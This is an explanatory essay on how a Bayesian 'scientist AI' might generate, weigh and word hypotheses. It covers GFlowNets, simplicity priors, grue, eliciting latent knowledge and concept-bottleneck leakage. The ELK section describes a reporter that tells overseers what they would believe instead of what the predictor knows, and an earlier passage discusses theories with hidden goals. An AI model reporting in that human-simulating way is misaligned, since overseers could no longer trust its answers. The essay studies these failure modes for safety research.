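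In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) measured how risky it is for a system to keep only one hypothesis. Across 15 runs on the same data, which followed a straight line, the system's average squared error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. The system accepted every revision, so a bad revision could permanently replace a good hypothesis.

The method keeps several sentences and filters the revisions. One version always accepts a revision that fits the latest data at least as well as the original, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. For example, revising theory A to theory C lowers the likelihood by a factor of 81, so the system would accept that change about 1% of the time. On one task, this filter raised accuracy by 22 percentage points.

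The rule would always accept a change from theory A to theory B, because the two fit equally well. With the priors we used earlier, B is only a quarter as probable as A, which an exact method would take into account. Zhang and colleagues had to leave the prior out because they couldn't calculate the probability that a language model gives to a whole hypothesis. Their populations therefore only approximate the posterior, and the acceptance rule doesn't favour shorter sentences.

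A second version weights each hypothesis by how well it fits the data. In a task where the hidden rule was whether a number's digits have an even sum, it got every test case right in every run. Five separate runs of the original system with equal votes averaged 67%, because the runs that missed the rule outvoted the ones that found it.

### How generative flow networks sample theories

A population of hypotheses has to be rebuilt for each new dataset. Bengio and colleagues would prefer to train a neural network that produces theories on demand, in proportion to their posterior probability. Their main candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021.

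A GFlowNet builds a theory one piece at a time. Suppose it starts with "lit" and can either stop, which gives theory C, or add "warm". If it adds "warm", it can stop at theory A or add "snail-free" to get theory B. Multiplying likelihood by prior gave scores of 0.00299 for A, 0.00075 for B and 0.00015 for C, which we can multiply by 100,000 to get 299, 75 and 15.

If 389 litres of water enter a pipe at "lit", 15 litres must leave at C and 374 must continue to "warm and lit" for each theory to receive the right amount. At "warm and lit", 299 litres leave at A and the last 75 flow on to B. The network should therefore stop at "lit" with probability 15/389, or 4%. If it continues, it should stop at "warm and lit" with probability 299/374, or 80%. With these probabilities, it produces A 77% of the time, B 19% and C 4%, which are the posteriors we calculated with Bayes' rule.

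In a realistic problem, nobody knows the total of 389, because there are too many theories to add up. The network learns it during training as an extra number, Z. If there is only one way to build each theory, one common training method tries to make this equation true for every theory:

Z × (probability that the network builds the theory) = likelihood × prior

After each attempt, training adjusts the network and Z to reduce the difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If the network can build the same theory in several orders, such as "warm" then "lit" or "lit" then "warm", the full equation divides the theory's score among those orders so that the theory isn't counted more than once.

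Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the network for high scores, so its best strategy would be to produce theory A every time. That would violate the equation for B and C, which have positive scores but would have no chance of appearing. Training on the equation is meant to correct this, so that the network keeps producing rival theories. The correction only happens if training includes B and C, or theories similar enough for the network to generalise. A GFlowNet can still miss a large group of good theories if its training never includes any of them.

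Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which GFlowNets sampled causal models approximately in proportion to their posterior probability. There are 29,281 ways to draw causal arrows among just five variables without creating a loop, more than a person could check by hand. But the models in these experiments were the short, domain-specific theories mentioned earlier. A theory written in free text has far more possible versions, and the network needs a reliable score for each one it generates.

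### Patterns that are only noise

A system that proposes many hypotheses will eventually find one that fits by luck. Suppose a model suggests 100 rules that have nothing to do with algae, such as "tanks bloom if the owner bought them on a weekday", and each has a 50% chance of being right about any given tank. Each rule then has a 9/256, or 3.5%, chance of getting at least seven of the eight tanks right. About three or four of the 100 should do as well as theory A, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

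Testing the rules on eight new tanks would expose most of the lucky ones, because each again has only a 3.5% chance of getting seven or more right. But if the owner shows the model its mistakes on the new tanks and asks for another revision, those tanks are no longer held out, and she needs new ones for the next test.

A hypothesis can fit noise even in a careful experiment. On the invented language, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 95% of the problems when it proposed one rule per round, but only 85% when it proposed five. They suspect that the rule chosen from the five for its fit to the known examples sometimes did not generalise. In HypoBench, random errors in the outcomes reduced the best model's recovery from 93.8% to 40%, and irrelevant features reduced it to 38%.

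More data helps if the system uses it well. When *Searching for What Matters* increased its datasets from 10,000 rows to 10 million, HypAgent's combined score for correctness and coverage rose from 0.44 to 0.61. Most of the other systems did not improve, and some got worse.

Agents can also try to refute a hypothesis. In 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced a system for this called POPPER, which is unrelated to the rule-learning program of the same name. Its agents work out what else should be true if the hypothesis is true, then test those consequences with data. Each test produces an e-value, a number that would average no more than 1 if the hypothesis were false. The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product becomes large enough. For example, e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 give 24, which passes a threshold of 20. If the hypothesis is false, the product has at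 most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many tests the agents run.

This limits the number of lucky successes, but the agents still have to choose relevant tests. An agent might reason that if overfeeding causes blooms, the tanks nearest the nephew's chair should bloom more often. But they might do so because the chair is by the window, where the tanks get more light. The e-value would be high and the statistics correct, but the result would be evidence about the effect of light rather than overfeeding.

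In subjects with an established theory, researchers can also use logic to check a hypothesis against that theory. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-Descartes, which generates formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover to compare them with known laws. A formula that fits the measurements by luck is unlikely to follow from those laws. So far, this method works only for certain problems in the physical sciences. It also helps less when a true hypothesis doesn't follow from the known laws because they are incomplete.

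### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Some hypotheses from language models have passed laboratory tests. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of these drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The same year, the non-profit FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had suggested a glaucoma drug, ripasudil, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug helped eye cells clear away debris in laboratory tests. Neither result shows that the drugs would help patients with these diseases.

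In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but they describe the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. In mathematics, a computer can check thousands of candidates for almost nothing, whereas a biological test may take months, cost a great deal and give an ambiguous answer. People can therefore test only a few of the biological hypotheses that a language model writes in an afternoon.

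Successes are also hard to interpret when scientists choose which hypotheses to test. If a system proposes 30 drugs, scientists choose five to test and one works, the result depends partly on the scientists' choice. Readers can't estimate how often the system's hypotheses are right from a report of the one successful drug. They could estimate this for the robot Adam, because its developers reported the results for all 20 hypotheses about yeast that it tested.

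## Choosing a prior that favours simple theories

Theories A and B fit the eight tanks equally well, so only the prior puts A ahead.

Ignoring the prior and judging theories only by fit would be worse. "Warm, lit tanks bloom, except tank 8" fits all eight tanks, so its likelihood is nine times theory A's. But anyone can build a theory like this after seeing the data by adding an exception for every failure, and it gives the same forecast as A for any new tank. A prior that favours simple theories penalises exceptions. If "except tank 8" adds 5 bits (2 for "except" and 3 to pick one tank out of eight), the theory's prior is 1/32 of A's, and A remains more probable by 32 to 9.

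Bayes' rule penalises some complicated theories even without such a prior. Suppose theory D is just the claim that each kind of tank either usually blooms or usually doesn't. There are eight kinds of tank, so D covers 256 rules, including A and B. Because D leaves so much open, most of these rules fit the data badly, and its likelihood, averaged over all 256, is 0.0023, about a twentieth of A's. This effect can't separate A from B, because each is a single definite rule.

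### Turning lengths into probabilities

We have been halving a theory's prior for every extra bit because of how codes work. Suppose the four items on the owner's menu are "warm" (00), "lit" (01), "snail-free" (10) and "stop" (11). Theory C is then 0111, theory A is 000111 and theory B is 00011011. The stop marker ensures that no theory's code is the beginning of another's, which makes this a prefix code. Without the marker, someone who received 01 couldn't tell whether theory C was complete or more conditions were coming.

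We can write a theory at random by flipping a coin for each bit and stopping as soon as we have a complete theory. The chance of getting C is 1/2⁴, the chance of A is 1/2⁶ and the chance of B is 1/2⁸. A sequence of flips can't produce two theories, because we stop at the first, so the probabilities of all the theories add up to no more than 1, as they must in a prior. In general, a theory of L bits gets a prior of 2^(−L). The stop marker adds 2 bits to every theory, so it doesn't change the posteriors we calculated without it.

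The argument also works in reverse. Given any prior, we can design a code in which a theory with probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, so choosing a prior is nearly the same as choosing a language.

The statistician Jorma Rissanen used this connection in 1978 to propose the principle of minimum description length. It selects the theory that gives the shortest total message:

total = bits for the theory + bits for the data, given the theory

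With our 10% allowance for error, each correct prediction takes 0.15 bits to encode and each wrong one takes 3.3. Without the stop marker, A totals 8.4 bits, B 10.4 and C 12.7. Bayes' rule gave the same ranking, because adding code lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. But someone using minimum description length usually keeps only the theory with the shortest total.

The totals also show that the evidence is weak. The owner could list the eight results directly in 8 bits, one for each tank, so theory A hasn't saved her any bits yet. With 80 tanks in the same proportions, theory A would need 48 bits and the list would need 80.

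### Universal languages

The owner's menu can express only a few theories. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff extended the coin-flipping idea to every theory that a computer can run. The random bits now form a program for a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend this approach as a general account of learning from data. Bengio and colleagues cite Solomonoff for their own prior. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, since that would require knowing which programs eventually stop.

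Solomonoff added up the probabilities of all the programs that make the same predictions. This matters even for the tanks, because theory A's two conditions can be written in two orders and theory B's three conditions in six. If we count every order, A's lead over B shrinks from 4:1 to 4:3.

Solomonoff's prior depends on which universal language the programs use, but a result known as the invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose someone has written a theory in language V, and we want it in language U. We can write an interpreter for V in U and put the theory after it. If the interpreter takes c bits, then

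shortest length in U ≤ shortest length in V + c

The number c is the same for every theory. The same argument works from U to V, with an interpreter of some other length. So a theory's lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, and its priors differ by at most a constant factor. If two theories keep making different predictions, enough data will outweigh any advantage this factor gives one of them.

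The amount of data needed can be large. Even a small interpreter, of 10,000 bits, could in the worst case give the wrong theory a head start of 2^10,000. Each tank that one theory gets right and the other gets wrong changes the odds by a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits, so the owner would need more than 3,000 tanks favouring the right theory to overcome that head start. She has only two tanks that distinguish the theories, and they cancel out because each favours a different one.

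### One new word reverses the result

Suppose the owner's language replaces the word "snail-free" with "ripe", which means "warm, lit and free of snails". Theory B then becomes "ripe tanks bloom", which has one condition instead of three. The table leaves out the stop marker.

| Theory | Bits with the original words | Posterior | Bits with "ripe" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 77% | 4 | 20% |
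| B | 6 | 19% | 2 | 79% |
| C | 2 | 4% | 2 | 1% |

With the same data, the forecast chance of a bloom in a new warm, lit tank with snails falls from 75% to 27%.

An obvious remedy is to count the bits used for definitions too. If defining "ripe" takes 6 bits and using it takes 2, then B takes 8 bits, more than the 6 it took in the original words. The new word saves space only if at least two theories use it. This seems fair, but it assumes that "warm", "lit" and "snail-free" were the right words to start with.

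The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard it is to justify such a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his example, the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the second predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

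Whether "grue" looks more complicated than "green" depends on which words are taken as basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. But if the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, then "green" has to be defined as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't tell from the form of the definitions which words are the simple ones. Observations made before the date can't settle this either, so until then the choice depends entirely on the prior.

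*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems that defenders of Solomonoff's theory still need to answer convincingly. The invariance theorem doesn't settle it, because its guarantee applies only once there is enough data. *Law without law* (2017) notes the same limit on its own theorem about prediction. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the grue language to a programming language that has the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy in place of multiplication. A programmer could still calculate xy as (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) ÷ 2, but every program that multiplies would be longer.

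Goodman's own answer was to prefer "green" to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past generalisations. If two hypotheses fit past observations equally well, we should choose the one whose terms are better entrenched. This describes how people generalise more than it explains why doing so should work, and Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that it fails as a solution. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) instead identifies legitimate generalisations with the models that scientists regard as the state of the art.

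For a scientist AI, entrenchment is at least a practical reason to write theories in words that people already use. The disadvantage is that theories using a new concept start with a lower prior, even when the concept is useful. For example, if snails prevent algae, "ripe" is a better word than any on the owner's original list.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open. They concede in their 2026 paper that even an honest system could be wrong because it has a bad prior.

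### Counting symbols, code or words

Someone building a system has to choose a specific prior, and researchers have tried several. The simplest is based on the number of symbols needed to write a theory in a logical language. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, used a prior of this kind to model how people learn categories. Their grammar builds a rule through a series of choices: whether to add another alternative with "or", whether to add another condition with "and", which property to use and what value it must have. The rule's prior is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

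Longer rules need more choices, so the prior falls roughly exponentially with length. In one example, a rule with a single condition had a prior tens of thousands of times higher than a rule with four conditions split between two alternatives. How much the prior falls depends on the probabilities of the individual choices. If "or" has a low probability, adding an alternative lowers the prior more than adding a condition. Goodman and colleagues had no reason to prefer particular probabilities, so they averaged over all possible values. As a result, repeating a property lowers the prior less than introducing a new one. Replacing one of the four properties in the longer rule with a repeat of another nearly tripled its prior.

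The allowance for error matters as much as the prior. The single-condition rule mislabelled two of nine examples, while the longer rule got all nine right. The model ranked single-condition rules highest when the assumed rate of exceptions was about 37%, and the longer rule highest when it was 0.25%. The model's predictions agreed well with how people classified new objects, so this way of counting symbols partly reflects what people find simple.

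A prior like this gives no probability to a theory that its grammar can't express. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, compared his system with one that used 28 logical building blocks. People quickly learned the category "shapes with the majority colour", but the logical system never could, because its designers hadn't included the building blocks needed to express it.

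General-purpose code avoids this limit, and its length is easy to measure. But a character count depends on style. Renaming `temperature` to `t` makes a program shorter and harder to read without changing its meaning. Libraries create a larger problem. One short instruction can load thousands of lines of someone else's code, so a program's length depends on what the designers count as part of the language.

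The third option is a language model's probability for the sentence that states the theory. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the sentence's probability. This amounts to a code in which common phrases are short. This option requires no grammar or menu, and it includes a lot of knowledge about which claims are sensible. A model trained on text about aquariums would probably give "Lit tanks bloom" a higher probability than "Tanks bloom on Tuesdays", although they are about the same length.

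Its main weakness is that it measures wording. Suppose "Algae bloom in warm, lit tanks" takes 30 bits and "Illuminated aquaria of elevated temperature develop algae" takes 50. The two sentences make the same claim, but the first has a prior about a million times higher. In principle, we could fix this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to state a claim, but nobody can list them. When Ellis used a small language model as the prior for hypotheses about invented categories of shapes, the prior was highly sensitive to syntax. He then trained a different prior on people's judgements, and the system explained 81% of the variation in their answers. In a simpler game with numbers, a prior over Python programs matched people less well than one over English sentences, even after similar training.

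The other weakness is that a language model's prior reflects what people already believed when they wrote its training text. Around 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then discovered that a bacterium causes many of them. A language model trained only on text from before their discovery would have given "bacteria cause stomach ulcers" a very low prior, which only strong evidence could have overcome. Training a prior on human judgements, as Ellis did, makes it less sensitive to wording but doesn't reduce the influence of existing beliefs.

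### Do language models prefer simpler hypotheses?

Recent experiments suggest that language models often favour simpler rules when making predictions. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 strings of zeros and ones with labels that fitted two rules. One rule copied the first digit, and the other took the majority of three particular digits. On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to follow the simpler rule, copying the first digit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

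They also trained small models from scratch on sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the previous symbol or the previous three. The models learned to tell which kind of sequence they had been given, and used the simpler pattern when it was enough. They weren't told to prefer it, and both kinds were equally common in training. Deora and colleagues explain the result by the same effect that counted against theory D: the more flexible pattern has many more possible versions, most of which fit badly. But models trained only on the complex sequences never used the simpler pattern, so the preference seems to come from seeing problems of varying difficulty.

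*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) connects this to description length. The error a language model is trained to minimise equals the length of a code that sends data one item at a time, using the earlier items to predict the next. A learner that settles on a complicated pattern usually has to see many items before it predicts well, so its code needs more bits for the early items. The effect may be stronger in larger models. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a large forecasting model favoured simple continuations more consistently than smaller ones.

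A scientist AI also has to write its hypotheses down, and the results for this task are worse. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, described fictional worlds to seven language models and asked them to explain observations. If rats and squirrels are both rodents, for example, "all rodents are mammals" can replace separate hypotheses about rats and squirrels. They recorded whether a model's hypotheses explained all the observations and whether they were the simplest set that did.

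With one missing fact and a shallow hierarchy of categories, all seven models scored above 80% on both measures. With several missing facts and deeper hierarchies, they often found explanations that worked but were not the simplest. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 but still had this problem. One common mistake was to repeat an observation as its own explanation, as in "tank 1 blooms because tank 1 blooms". Worked examples helped if they were as complex as the test questions. Newer models have since replaced all seven and may do better.

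Asking a language model to judge which hypothesis is simpler can introduce bias. *BiasScope* (2026) lists biases of language models used as judges, including preferences for needlessly complex solutions and for familiar concepts over more accurate ones.

### Why human theories might have an advantage

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio expects a prior based on length to favour theories that people have already published. The system could refer to such a theory by its position in a catalogue of human knowledge instead of writing it out. If the catalogue held 100 million papers, 27 bits would be enough to identify any one of them. The system would have to write out a new theory in full, though the description would be shorter if it used existing concepts.

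Bengio sees this as a safety advantage, because a system that considers every published theory is less likely to miss a danger that one of them predicts. Encoding theories this way is entrenchment expressed in bits, and it has the same limits. The eighteenth-century theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston would take the same 27 bits as the oxygen theory that replaced it. Bengio relies on the data to eliminate the bad theories, which should work where there is plenty of data. The catalogue also has to be part of the language, so somebody has to decide what goes into it.

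Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to theories that contain hidden goals. Ten extra bits of instructions would lower a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and they expect elaborate schemes to need many more. The penalty also depends on the language, and it may be smaller in English, which has short words for wanting and deceiving.

### Theories that are cheap to apply

Limited computing power also leads the system to prefer theories that need less computation, even though this preference is not written into the prior. This is why the system may favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules.

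Suppose an experiment has 1,000 possible results. Quantum physics, worked out exactly, gives a probability of 0.9 to the result that occurred. If a network can't do that calculation and spreads its estimate evenly, it gives each result a probability of only 0.001 under quantum physics. A rule from chemistry narrows the possibilities to ten results, including the one that occurred, and gives each about 0.09. Exact calculation would favour quantum physics by 10 to 1, but the network's estimates favour the chemistry rule by 90 to 1.

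Bengio and colleagues accept that the choice of theory will therefore depend on the problem. This is sensible if the aim is to find the most useful theory for a prediction. But someone reading the posterior could easily mistake it for the probability that the theory is true. The posterior could also change when the developers buy more computers, without any new data. And if only a theory that needs a lot of computation predicts some rare danger, the system will give that danger too little weight.

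An explicit penalty would be easier to audit. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the time adds one bit to the total. Someone checking the system could then see how much of a theory's disadvantage came from its length and how much from its running time.

### Short theories can be unreadable

Bengio and colleagues expect compact theories that take little computation to apply to resemble human explanations. Bengio's reason is that a few separate statements take far fewer bits than an opaque alternative. This is convincing when the alternative is a neural network with a million parameters, but much less so when it is a shorter program.

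A standard compression tool might reduce a well-written program of 100,000 bits to 30,000, and the code to unpack it might add another 10,000. The packed version makes the same predictions and its prior is 2^60,000 times higher, but nobody can read it. Compression removes the repetition found in readable writing, such as full variable names and familiar sentence patterns. The shortest program would look like random digits, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it further.

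The 2026 design may avoid part of this problem. It should give the packed and unpacked programs the same probability, since one is true exactly when the other is. But then the prior does nothing to make the system show people the readable version.

A theory that takes little compute to apply isn't necessarily readable either. People and networks both have limited computing power, but different tasks are easy for each. For example, a computer can use a table with 2,000 entries instantly, while a person can barely take it in.

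Length is still a good warning sign, as Batzoglou's bloated formulas showed, and penalising it discourages such theories. To make the remaining theories readable, designers have to add something else, such as a fixed vocabulary, a penalty for new definitions or a ban on programs that unpack other programs.

Bengio suggests rewarding hypotheses for how accurately the system can translate them into ordinary language and back. He acknowledges that this may not work for a whole theory. In that case, he would settle for concepts that people can understand, even if the relationships between them have no short description in words. The owner would still know what "warm" and "lit" meant, but might not be able to follow the formula connecting them to algae.

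## Testing whether the words mean the same to the system and its reader

The owner may know exactly what she means by "warm" and still misread theory A, because the system might use the word differently. Suppose she calls a tank warm above 25°C, while the system's threshold is 22°C. Her cool tanks were all at 21°C or below and her warm ones at 26°C or above, so both definitions classify all eight the same way, and theory A fits the data equally well under either. But for a lit tank at 23°C, the theory gives a 10% chance of a bloom by her definition and 90% by the system's.

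If she asks for that forecast, the 90% will surprise her and she will probably discover the misunderstanding, but she won't if she relies on her own reading of the theory instead. Theory A is readable, and it is faithful because the system bases its forecasts on it, but neither property guarantees that she and the system mean the same thing by its words.

### Translating without a dictionary

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a more general version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is translating a language unrelated to any she knows. Its speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so she translates it as "rabbit". But the word could also mean an attached rabbit part, since those are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one,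 but she would first have to translate "the same", and she can adjust that translation to fit either guess. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers say and do and still disagree.

The disagreement over "warm" is easier to settle because one question about a tank at 23°C would reveal it. If two meanings gave the same forecast for every possible tank, the difference between them could never harm a fish. The difference is dangerous when the meanings agree in every case people have checked but disagree in some other case.

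AI safety researchers call this kind of problem eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action. A robber could put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast that picture, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow, but people watching the forecast video would think the diamond was safe. So the researchers want to train another component, a reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

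People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

Nothing in training clearly favors the direct translator. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistake.

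The same thing could happen with "warm". Suppose a thermometer sticks at 26°C while the water cools to 20°C, and the system can tell from the heater's electricity use that something is wrong. A direct translator would say that the tank isn't warm, while a human simulator would say that it is, because the owner would conclude that from the thermometer.

Preferring the simpler reporter favors the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. It might be, since it needs only a mapping from the predictor's terms to ours, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the mapping could become enormous. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, translating its state into "there are three people in the room" might take more instructions than imitating a person.

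In early 2022, the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports awards totalling $274,000 and gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose the robber raises the screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", while the honest answer would stay the same. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but completely changes what that state represents.

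These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case. But the counterexample about sentences is a concern for a scientist AI, which is supposed to reason in sentences.

### How use is supposed to fix meaning

Bengio and colleagues call their requirement semantic coverage. A system has it if it never confidently rules out the meaning the reader intended, unless the data logically exclude that meaning. Suppose the system gives the two thresholds for "warm" a probability of 50% each. For a lit tank at 23°C, the forecast is then

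0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

This is less informative than 10% or 90%, but it warns the owner that something is unsettled.

They expect a system to learn the intended meaning through what they call semantic anchoring. The statement "Tank 3 is warm" has to help explain many records at once: thermometer readings, paraphrases, translations, what people have written about the tank, and the statements it implies or contradicts. A private meaning might fit some of these records but should conflict with others.

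A private meaning should also take more bits to describe. If "above 25°C, except on Sundays" takes 12 bits more than "above 25°C", the longer meaning has a prior 4,096 times lower. To make up for that, it would have to correctly predict at least four tanks that the ordinary meaning got wrong, since each adds 3.2 bits of evidence.

This argument works well against contrived meanings like the one about Sundays, but it can't separate 22°C from 25°C as the threshold for "warm", because both numbers take the same number of bits. Only usage can do that. Suppose an aquarium guide would call a 23°C tank "cool" with probability 0.9 if "warm" starts at 25°C, and 0.1 if it starts at 22°C. Each independent guide that calls such a tank cool then multiplies the odds of 25°C over 22°C by 9, so three guides multiply them by 729. For a word as common as "warm", a system trained on most of the internet should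 find plenty of evidence like this.

However, the system would learn how most people use the word, and the reader may use it differently. Goldfish keepers and breeders of tropical fish probably disagree about which tanks are warm. If the owner's threshold is unusual, she would misread the system even if it had learned the standard meaning perfectly.

The meaning of rare terms is harder to establish. If a word appears in only three old papers, and never next to a measurement, the system has almost no evidence of what it means. Semantic coverage would then require the system to remain uncertain, but defining this requirement doesn't ensure that the network meets it. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will with enough data and computation, partly because existing language models already handle meaning well.

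A system can't learn a concept from human usage if people don't have that concept. Christiano and colleagues raised this as an objection to learning the prior, the earlier proposal in which people judge a text of background knowledge. The most accurate model of the vault might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to answer questions about either.

The human simulator is also a problem for anchoring, because "what people would call warm" fits people's statements about warmth at least as well as the real temperature does. The scientist AI is partly protected because it stores labels as things people said, and Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain those records best. That should hold when people make different mistakes, but it is less clear that the real temperature is the better explanation if everyone reads the same stuck thermometer.

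In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that the system might withhold things it knows, but that with enough data and computation people could trust its confident answers. This guarantee depends on the system and its reader meaning the same thing by the same words. If the system is certain that a 23°C tank is warm, but the tank's owner doesn't count 23°C as warm, its honest answer gives the owner a false belief.

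When an audience member asked which part of the research programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking the variables' meanings against those an ordinary language model gives the same words. That would catch a system that had drifted from common usage, but it would help much less with rare terms, which the ordinary model may not understand either.

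Bengio and colleagues add that isolated misunderstandings would not undermine their safety argument, which concerns errors coordinated across many questions to sustain a harmful plan. This argument is reasonable for hidden plans, but a single misread word could still kill the fish. They describe their claims about meaning as premises to test in any real system. Nobody has trained such a system yet, so the available evidence comes from other kinds of model.

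### A label that carries more than its meaning

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a middle layer of named concepts. One part takes a photograph and gives each concept a score, such as 0.9 for "warm". Another part predicts the outcome from those scores. A person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong.

A score can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first part of a network gives warm tanks a "warm" score of 0.93 if they have snails and 0.97 if they don't. Anyone reading either number would conclude that the tank is warm. The second part of the network can also use the score to distinguish tanks with snails from those without, and could forecast a bloom at 0.97 but not at 0.93.

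A concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, because training usually rewards accurate predictions as well as accurate concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. The model may learn to encode clues about spread in the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score would then also change the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for no medical reason.

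They also trained models on a simple artificial problem with two yes-or-no concepts, where the outcome was "yes" if either concept was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept resembled the outcome more than the concept itself.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which contains nothing else. Training a score to identify warm tanks makes it sufficient but not necessarily minimal, because the score can also contain information about snails.

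Even an irrelevant concept can become useful this way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) considers a network that must classify digits as odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on images that contain neither digit. The true values of both concepts are always "no", so they can't help predict the answer, but the network's graded scores for them still did.

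Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the hidden information. On one artificial dataset in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a network that used graded scores was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 48.6% for one that used rounded scores. Rounding also discards legitimate information about how certain the network was of each concept, which may explain some of the difference.

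In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured leakage in five models. One task was to predict whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from 39 concepts, such as "bald" or "wearing a necktie". They ranked the concepts from least to most relevant, then predicted the answer from the least relevant concept alone, from the two least relevant, and so on. They did this once with the concepts' true values and once with the model's scores. If the scores give better predictions than the true values, they must contain extra information. The leakage figure averages this advantage on a scale from 0% to 100%.

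| Model | Source of concept labels in training | Accuracy on the task (F1) | Accuracy on the concepts (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 41% |
| LaBo | CLIP, an image-and-text model | 0.97 | 0.38 | 42% |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 53% |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.98 | 0.32 | 92% |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 0.95 | 0.51 | 99% |

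In both accuracy columns, 1 is perfect. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so four of the five models were no better than guessing, or barely better, at recognising the concepts they named, though all five were excellent at the task. Someone who judged the explanations by prediction accuracy would have trusted them. Leakage varied a lot between datasets. On photographs of birds, it was 10% for the standard model and 1% or 2% for the rest.

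A low leakage figure doesn't prove shared meaning either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

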